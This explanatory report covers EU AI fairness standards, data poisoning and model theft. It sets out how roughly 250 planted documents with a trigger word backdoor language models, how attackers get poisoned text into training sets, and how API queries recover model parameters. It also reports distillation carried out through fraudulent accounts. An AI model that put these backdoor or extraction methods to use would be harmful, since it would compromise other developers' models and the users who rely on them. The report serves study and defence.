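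### What a rejected applicant can find out

People the tool rejects will never see the bias profile, which goes only to the authorities. Napolitano argues that they can't contest a provider's decisions about bias because they have no right to know in advance which fairness objective it chose, which biases it found or how large a gap it considers acceptable. Past cases came to light because people pursued them. A credit applicant's lawsuit brought SCHUFA's credit scoring before the EU's Court of Justice, and the campaign group Global Witness uncovered how Facebook distributed job advertisements.

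Once a decision has significantly affected someone, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of the system's role in it. A rejected applicant can use that explanation to challenge an individual mistake, but needs figures for many people to show a pattern. Under Article 13, providers must tell deployers, where appropriate, how a system performs for particular groups, so an employer could learn more than an applicant can.

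Discrimination law partly makes up for this. A claimant has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to give any information could count against the employer. Publishing a short version of each bias profile would be more direct, and would reveal little about how the model works, because the short version needs to contain only the groups, metrics, tolerances and results. But providers might argue that the rule doesn't apply to them, as New York's employers did.

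### Where the metrics and the law diverge

A system can meet its provider's tolerances and still discriminate unlawfully. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, where someone is treated worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The fairness metrics can help show that a group is disadvantaged, but they don't show whether the rule is necessary.

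In France, for example, Facebook showed job advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women only 6% of the time, although the advertisers hadn't asked to target either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that its algorithms look for the people most likely to be interested, and compared this to advertising sports gear in a sports magazine. A provider could turn this claim about fairness into a metric by checking whether the women and men who see an advertisement are equally likely to respond. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator both found the system discriminatory in 2025.

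The law can also rule out the easiest way of meeting a metric. A provider that wants equal selection rates could set a lower cut-off score for women. But treating applicants differently because of their sex is direct discrimination unless it falls within the limits of positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice ruled that employers may not automatically prefer women over equally qualified men. A European employer that uses different cut-offs for men and women could therefore be breaking the law.

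Davis and Schmidt doubt that a standard can close this gap. Fundamental rights depend heavily on context, and a committee would need to write a great many documents to cover every context. In their view, a standard risks being either too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems and values. The draft leans towards vagueness, since it tells providers how to make and document a decision but leaves the decision open.

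The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements, so a provider can't use it to defeat a claim under discrimination law. However, a thick file showing that the provider followed a European standard may still impress a court.

### Private committees and public values

Harmonised standards traditionally deal with matters such as the strength of a crane or the temperature of a toy's battery. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* observes that the EU had never before used them to show compliance with fundamental rights. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this, the European Commission (2025) agreed that it "might appear as a new challenge" and said it had told the standards bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights.

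Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma raised by critics. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer questions of value by itself, but if it seeks agreement among companies, consumer groups and trade unions, whose interests conflict, it may never find any. The committee seems to have avoided the dilemma by letting each provider choose its own metrics, but that approach is open to Napolitano's complaint. Fixing the metrics in the standard would satisfy the complaint, but it would also make it matter more who sits on the committee.

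Corporate Europe Observatory says a few large companies dominate the work. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman, asking for public access to the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The committee's online platform currently lists its members but shows only which national standards body appointed each one. A code of conduct also stops participants from revealing who said what.

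The European Commission disputes the claim of dominance, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the results are on a platform that requires a login, the Commission has no official statistics, and "independents" may include consultants who work for companies. A count of experts also doesn't show how many hours each can spend on drafting. The EU does fund some participation by other interests. Its grants for all standards work average €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 a year for the European Trade Union Confederation.

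Much of the legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The European Commission argues that this ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC. But anyone who wants to influence the choice of metrics or tolerances has to do so before the standard is final.

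In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission's president that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to documents from the drafting process, such as agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) accepts that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also encourages the Commission to use its available means to make those bodies more open, though the Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission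 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made this suggestion public.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the standards bodies to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of technical knowledge it needs. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them, because a company's engineer could name their employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

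Other critics would rather take the value questions away from the committee. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that the Commission's scrutiny board check that new product laws don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the Commission write "common specifications", its own technical rules, for the rights questions that standards leave out. It also proposes a benchmarking institute to address questions the committee avoids or answers badly.

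Either of these could set a maximum gap for hiring tools, for example, and officials who answer to elected politicians would be responsible for the number. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it wasn't planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It sees its role as checking that a standard matches the law, and says it has no power to interfere further with technical content. Since the Act specifies no fairness metric or tolerance, a standard that leaves both to the provider may well pass that check.

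## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Data poisoning, unlike most bias, needs an attacker. Language models are an obvious target because developers train them on enormous amounts of web text, much of which anyone can write or edit. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic (the company that makes the AI model Claude), the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in a model, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

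### The experiment

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use far fewer examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and ran every combination three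 times.

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests becomes measurable only after the model has learned to refuse them.

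The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the text it produced:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, given the text before it. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50, so a high value means that the text is hard to predict. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. They tried nothing in between, so the real threshold for this backdoor could be well below 250.

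The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data this was. It also shows how many documents an attacker would have needed to control 0.1% of the data, the share that an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues had assumed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
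|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, that is one planted token in about 620,000.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used a partly trained copy of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

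The researchers point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so most of it doesn't train the model on what should follow the trigger.

The share of planted data is still a natural measure for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text, using the formula

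Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model − 1,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens. How fast Δ grows with ε depends on the model and on how far its training has progressed. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean data, unlike one who only wants to control its response to a rare phrase.

### Planting examples in fine-tuning data

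Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, so an attacker could also try to get in at that stage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word phrase followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that this barely changed the success rate. The equation that they fitted to the results is

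success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the total number of examples and b is the number of planted ones. For a success rate of 80%, b has to be about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The planted share therefore falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have led them to a different equation.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the trigger that makes a model answer in German. With between 50 and 90 planted examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. But when they changed the learning rate, which controls how much each example alters the model, the number needed in the smallest set ranged from 20 to 90. A standard therefore could not safely treat any particular number of planted examples as harmless.

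### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, which they list as a main limitation. They also studied only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more documents.

In their smaller tests, further training weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. However, these examples trained the models against the exact behaviour the backdoor produced. Developers do something similar when they teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but nobody would write examples against favouring one school's certificate without already suspecting a problem.

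Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a fuller version of post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. In the most successful version of the attack, the trigger made the largest model carry out a harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest model. The planted text made up 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. With about 500,000 planted tokens, close to the amount in those documents, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model.

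Planted opinions seem to fade more easily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted claims that one company was better than a rival, without any trigger. After pretraining, their largest poisoned model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. About 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning in the smallest model, and under 15% in the two largest.

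Larger models therefore kept more of the backdoor in one study and less of the planted opinion in the other. One possible reason is that instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions but does not include the trigger. Neither study tested a model as large as the ones companies now sell.

### How planted text reaches a training set

Poisoning experiments usually start with the planted documents already in the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker would get them there and identifies two weaknesses in how people share large datasets.

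Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because copying the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then, a website's domain name may have expired and passed to a new owner, who can put anything at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

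The other weakness is the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but developers usually train on a copy of the encyclopaedia made on a particular date. A bad edit made just before the copying program reaches the page stays in the copy even after volunteers correct the live page. The program visited pages in a predictable order, so an attacker could have estimated when to make the edit. The researchers recommended randomising the order or holding back recent edits until trusted editors had time to check them. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

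Graf and colleagues estimated how often text from public comment sections would end up in training data. They multiplied the share of web pages with comments, the share of comments that remain after software extracts the page's text, and the share of those pages that pass the developer's filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 of them into the data. That is a lot of work by hand but not for automated software. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, and they tested only one set of filters. The comments also averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents in the 2025 experiment, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. Attackers may find it easier to influence models for languages with little text online,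 because the planted text would make up more of the total.

### Poisoning a model against a group

An attacker can also use poisoning to make a model unfair. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues, in which as few as 100 planted fine-tuning examples made a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. If the phrase were the name of a women's college, a CV tool built on the model could mark down everyone who studied there. An attacker could also target a socio-economic group by using its members' shared writing style as the trigger. Comparing error rates by group, as the draft European bias standard envisages, would reveal the attack only if it affected enough people in the test. Suppose that without the attack the tool wrongly rejects 20% of suitable women, and that one suitable woman in 500 went to the college. Even if the attack made the tool reject all of the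 college's graduates, the rate for women would rise by only 0.16 percentage points.

### What a checksum can catch

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A dataset's maintainer can publish a hash for each item, and anyone who downloads the item later can recalculate the hash and compare the two. This check detects changes made after the maintainer calculated the hash, but not poisoning that was already in the item.

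| What happened | When someone calculated the hash | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| A new owner replaced the image at a listed address | When the maintainer listed the image | Hashes differ |
| The website saved the same image in another format | When the maintainer listed the image | Hashes differ |
| The page contained planted text from the start | When the maintainer listed the page | Hashes match |
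| A bad edit got into a Wikipedia snapshot | When Wikipedia published the snapshot | Hashes match |
| Someone altered a model file after its release | When the developer released the model | Hashes differ |
| A developer trained a model on planted text | When the developer released the model | Hashes match |

Matching hashes show that a file hasn't changed since the first hash, but not that it was safe at that point. A checksum therefore would not have stopped the 250 documents if they were already online when the developer collected them. It does stop the replaced image, and six of the ten datasets adopted the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. However, developers who use these checks also lose images that a website has harmlessly resized or re-encoded.

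A hash is little use if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash published next to it. To guard against this, the publisher can sign the file digitally with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, an industry coalition that writes standards for tracing digital content, applies signatures to datasets and models. A signed record can list the files used to make another file, such as a compressed dataset, so a user can trace that file back to a source they trust. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor will still sign the poisoned model.

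### Filters, backdoor tests and retraining

Developers filter web text mainly to remove junk. In the comment study, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues found that swapping in the planted text had no significant effect, so the filters were rejecting the pages for other reasons. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, so it would probably work better against the backdoor in the 250-document experiment than against persuasive false claims.

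Graf and colleagues suggest filters that use the source of the text, for example by treating comments separately from the main article or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends in *Development-time threats* that training data be monitored for statistical anomalies. Monitoring could reveal a large attack, but 250 documents hardly change the statistics of a collection with hundreds of millions. A random check of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

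Testing the finished model is difficult because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a program that tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all. Guessing a similar phrase doesn't help much, because phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor in the fine-tuning experiments. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it scores a CV slightly too generously.

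Researchers have developed more targeted methods. Some look for unusual words in a model's inputs, although harmless text contains many of these too. Others try to reconstruct the trigger from suspicious parts of the network or train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Ordinary performance tests can't replace these methods, because a backdoored model can score about as well as a clean one. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one. Hu and colleagues found the same for their 4-billion-parameter models after pretraining, when the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

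More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor the tester hasn't found. When Souly and colleagues put all the planted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In Pythia the rate fell much more slowly, and backdoors that initially worked equally well faded at different speeds. A developer therefore can't know how much clean training is enough. Retraining from scratch without the planted documents would remove the backdoor, but it is expensive, and the developer has to know which documents to leave out.

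### What ETSI requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, contains several provisions relevant to poisoning. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 says developers "shall" publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. With these hashes, the provider of the CV tool can check that nobody altered a downloaded language model's files after their release. The hashes don't help if the developer had already trained the model on planted text. The provision also doesn't cover hashes for training data, which would be the defence against pages that change after being listed.

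Provision 5.2.4-2 says that developers who use training data from public sources "shall" document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they use it in the model. ETSI's reason is that discovery of poisoned data "is likely to occur after training (if at all)". Under provision 5.2.4-2.1, the record "should" include at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. Because this is only a recommendation, a developer could arguably conform by writing only that it collected public web pages in the spring of 2026 with its own software.

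The missing details matter once somebody discovers an attack. Suppose a journalist reveals that the dishonest training school's website carried fake career profiles from 3 March to 20 May. A provider that recorded only "public web pages, spring 2026" can't tell whether its data is affected. If it kept the addresses, it knows that it used the site, but its copy might date from before the fake profiles appeared. If it also recorded that it collected the pages on 14 April, it can work out which versions of the tool it trained on them and retrain without them. A hash of each page would let it confirm that its copy matches a fake profile the journalist saved. Changing "should" to "shall" in provision 5.2.4-2.1 and adding such a hash would be a small revision with a clear benefit.

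Before training, such a record would help only if someone had already reported the site, or if the developer used it to exclude sources that anyone can edit. ETSI separately says developers shall apply "checks and sanitisation" to data, but doesn't specify which checks or how well they must work.

Under provision 5.4.2-2, operators "should" analyse the logs of a system in use for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by data poisoning. An employer might notice that applicants with one obscure certificate always score above 60. But the logs contain nothing unusual until somebody uses the trigger, and each employer sees only its own applicants. Operators "shall" keep logs of system and user actions, so an operator could conform by storing them and never checking them for signs of poisoning.

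Developers and operators "shall" also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. This could catch a model that performs badly, but the backdoored models in both studies would have passed the usual performance tests.

### What the draft European standard would add

The draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, covers data poisoning in clause 10.1 and model poisoning in clause 10.2. Each clause has headings for the five kinds of measure in Article 15 (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control). CEN-CENELEC defines "control" as limiting or managing the consequences over time. The free sample includes only the headings of these clauses, not their requirements. DIN sells the full draft from €149.80.

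Prevention will sometimes fail, so the five headings fit the evidence better than a list of preventive measures would. To detect an attack on the CV tool, the provider might look for certificates that raise scores for no good reason. The provider could respond by withdrawing the affected version and resolve the problem by retraining. To limit the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found, it could advise employers to have a recruiter read every CV before inviting the applicant.

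The division between the two clauses is less clear in practice. If planted documents got into the pretraining data of the language model that the CV tool is built on, the model's developer suffered data poisoning. The tool's provider received a compromised component, which looks more like model poisoning. But CEN-CENELEC's definition of model poisoning requires intentional manipulation of something such as the model's parameters, its training process or a pre-trained component, and this attacker manipulated only web pages, so it is unclear which clause the provider should follow. The provider also can't inspect the pretraining data unless the developer shares it, so it depends on the developer's records.

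Clause 11.4 covers "poisoning resistance testing". A provider could do this by planting harmless examples in a copy of its training data, checking whether its filters catch them, and measuring whether the trained model responds to the trigger. The 2025 experiment suggests that the standard should specify the number of planted examples as well as their share of the training data. Filling 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would take about 155,000 planted documents, and a filter that detected that many could easily miss 250.

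Running this test on a language model's pretraining would cost far more than most makers of hiring software could afford. The draft's third principle lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in the technical documentation. That exception would be reasonable for the language model's pretraining, but not for the provider's own fine-tuning. The CV tool learns from 100,000 old applications, about as many examples as in the largest of the Llama tests, so its provider could add 50 fake applications to a copy of that data, train the tool on it and check how its behaviour changes.

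## Copying a model through its public interface

Someone who wants to copy a model may need only a customer account. Developers usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs while the model stays on the developer's computers. Copying can take from a few dozen queries to many millions, depending on the model and what the copier wants from it.

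### Parameters, behaviour and capabilities

Some copiers want the model's parameters, which would let them run the model for free and study it in private.

Others want a model that behaves the same way, whatever its parameters are. Researchers judge such a copy by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original, including those the original gets wrong. A competitor that copied the CV tool faithfully would therefore copy its bias too. If the original wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants from group A and 40% from group B, the copy will do the same.

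Distillation can also transfer a capability, such as writing software, to a new model. The copier succeeds if the new model becomes good at the task, even if it often disagrees with the original. The current dispute between American and Chinese AI companies is about this kind of copying. It is the hardest of the three kinds to prevent, because the copier needs only the ordinary answers that every customer pays for.

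### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easily an attacker can recover the parameters of a logistic regression, a simple and widely used type of model. It turns d input numbers into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of inputs, w holds a weight for each input, and b is a constant. The product w·x means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. Rearranging the formula gives

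log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The attacker chose x and can see p, so each query gives one linear equation. There are d weights and one constant to find, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough.

Suppose a very simple version of the CV tool uses only an applicant's years of experience and years away from work, and returns p as a score out of 100. A competitor sends it three made-up CVs.

| Years of experience | Years away from work | Score | log(p / (1 − p)) |
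|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 | −0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 45 | −0.201 |
| 0 | 1 | 18 | −1.516 |

When both inputs are zero, only the constant is left, so b = −0.995. Subtracting that from the other two results gives a weight of 0.79 for experience and −0.52 for time away. The tool's real parameters in this example are −1, 0.8 and −0.5, and the small errors come from rounding the scores to whole numbers. The queries have to vary every input, because three CVs with no time away could not have revealed the weight on time away, however much their experience differed.

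On the data sets Tramèr and colleagues tested, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries depends on the number of input features, not the amount of training data, so collecting more data gives a company no extra protection.

The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries, in two and a half minutes and for $0.15. They copied a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, on BigML's service with 1,150 queries. A tree has no equation to solve, so they changed one input at a time and watched for a change in the reported confidence, which showed that the case had moved to a different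 branch.

Copying small neural networks took more queries because their equations are more complex and have more unknowns. No formula solves them directly, so the attacker adjusts the copy step by step until its outputs match the original's. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data.

A copy can also make model inversion, the reconstruction of training data, much easier. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recognition model with 41,216 queries and then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the original model's training data. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

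### Recovering one layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of parameters and many non-linear steps, so nobody can solve for every parameter this way. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker could still recover the last layer.

To choose the next token, a language model first calculates a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden dimension. The last layer, a matrix W, turns these into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

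scores = W · g(prompt),

where g stands for all the earlier layers. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096. Although each answer contains 32,000 scores, only 4,096 numbers can vary independently.

In a toy model with two hidden numbers and three tokens, the last layer makes the third token's score the sum of the other two. One prompt gives the scores 2, 3 and 5, and another gives 4, 1 and 5. A third prompt gives 6, 4 and 10, which an attacker could have calculated by adding the first two answers. Every further answer is also a combination of the first two, so the hidden dimension must be 2. To find the hidden dimension h of a real model, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and counts the answers that are not combinations of earlier ones. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on an open model with a hidden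 dimension of 2,048, the count stopped rising after about 2,048 prompts.

The same answers reveal the last layer, but only up to a transformation. Doubling every number in W and halving every hidden number would leave the scores unchanged. More generally, for any invertible h × h matrix G, a model with W·G as its last layer and its hidden numbers multiplied by G⁻¹ gives the same answers. The attack therefore recovers W·G for some unknown G.

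Real APIs didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. An attacker could therefore push any token into the top five. If a bias of B makes token i visible next to a reference token R, the difference between their original scores is

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B,

where z is a score and y a reported log-probability. With a bias of 10 and reported values of −5.01 for R and −0.01 for i, the original scores differ by 5. Each query reveals four scores in this way. A model the size of LLaMA 7B would need about 4,096 × 32,000 / 4, or 33 million, queries for the whole layer. Finding the hidden dimension takes only about 4 million, because the attacker needs the scores of slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt.

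Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They recovered the last layer of the two oldest and estimated the cost of doing the same for the other three.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
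| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. A model's hidden dimension is sensitive because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

The attack recovers only a model's last layer, which isn't enough to make a working copy. That layer contains about 131 million parameters in LLaMA 7B, roughly 2% of the model, and about 0.4% of the parameters in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. Other researchers have extracted other parts of language models, including their prompts and the procedure that picks each token, according to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank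 Language Model* (2024).

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can stop customers from setting a bias, replace it with a list of forbidden words, or refuse any query that both sets a bias and asks for probabilities. The last option makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. These restrictions also affect customers who use the bias to keep a model's output within a required format.

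### Distillation and the dispute with China

During distillation, the new model assigns a probability q to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the original model's probability for token i. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A copier who can't see the probabilities uses the text instead and minimises −ln q for each token that the original model wrote. Averaged over many answers, this comes to the same thing, so hiding the probabilities means the copier needs more text but doesn't prevent distillation.

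*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes between companies' distillation of their own models and adversarial distillation, which can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Most of the activity targeted coding, the use of software tools and multi-step tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can provide the reward signal for training another model, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind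 finished answers.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It reported that the companies went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

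US agencies made broader accusations on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on what its title calls "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

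Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal in itself. But their defense doesn't address the allegation of fraudulent accounts, or Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service, which restrict using their models to build competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's accusation within a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard practice.

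There is strong evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs. Reuters found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this in a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, so the evidence doesn't depend on an American competitor's claims. The evidence against particular companies is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies, but its post only describes these records and doesn't publish them.

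The least settled question is how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason these models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In a report published three days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the agencies' and Anthropic's disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies have what they need to do so.

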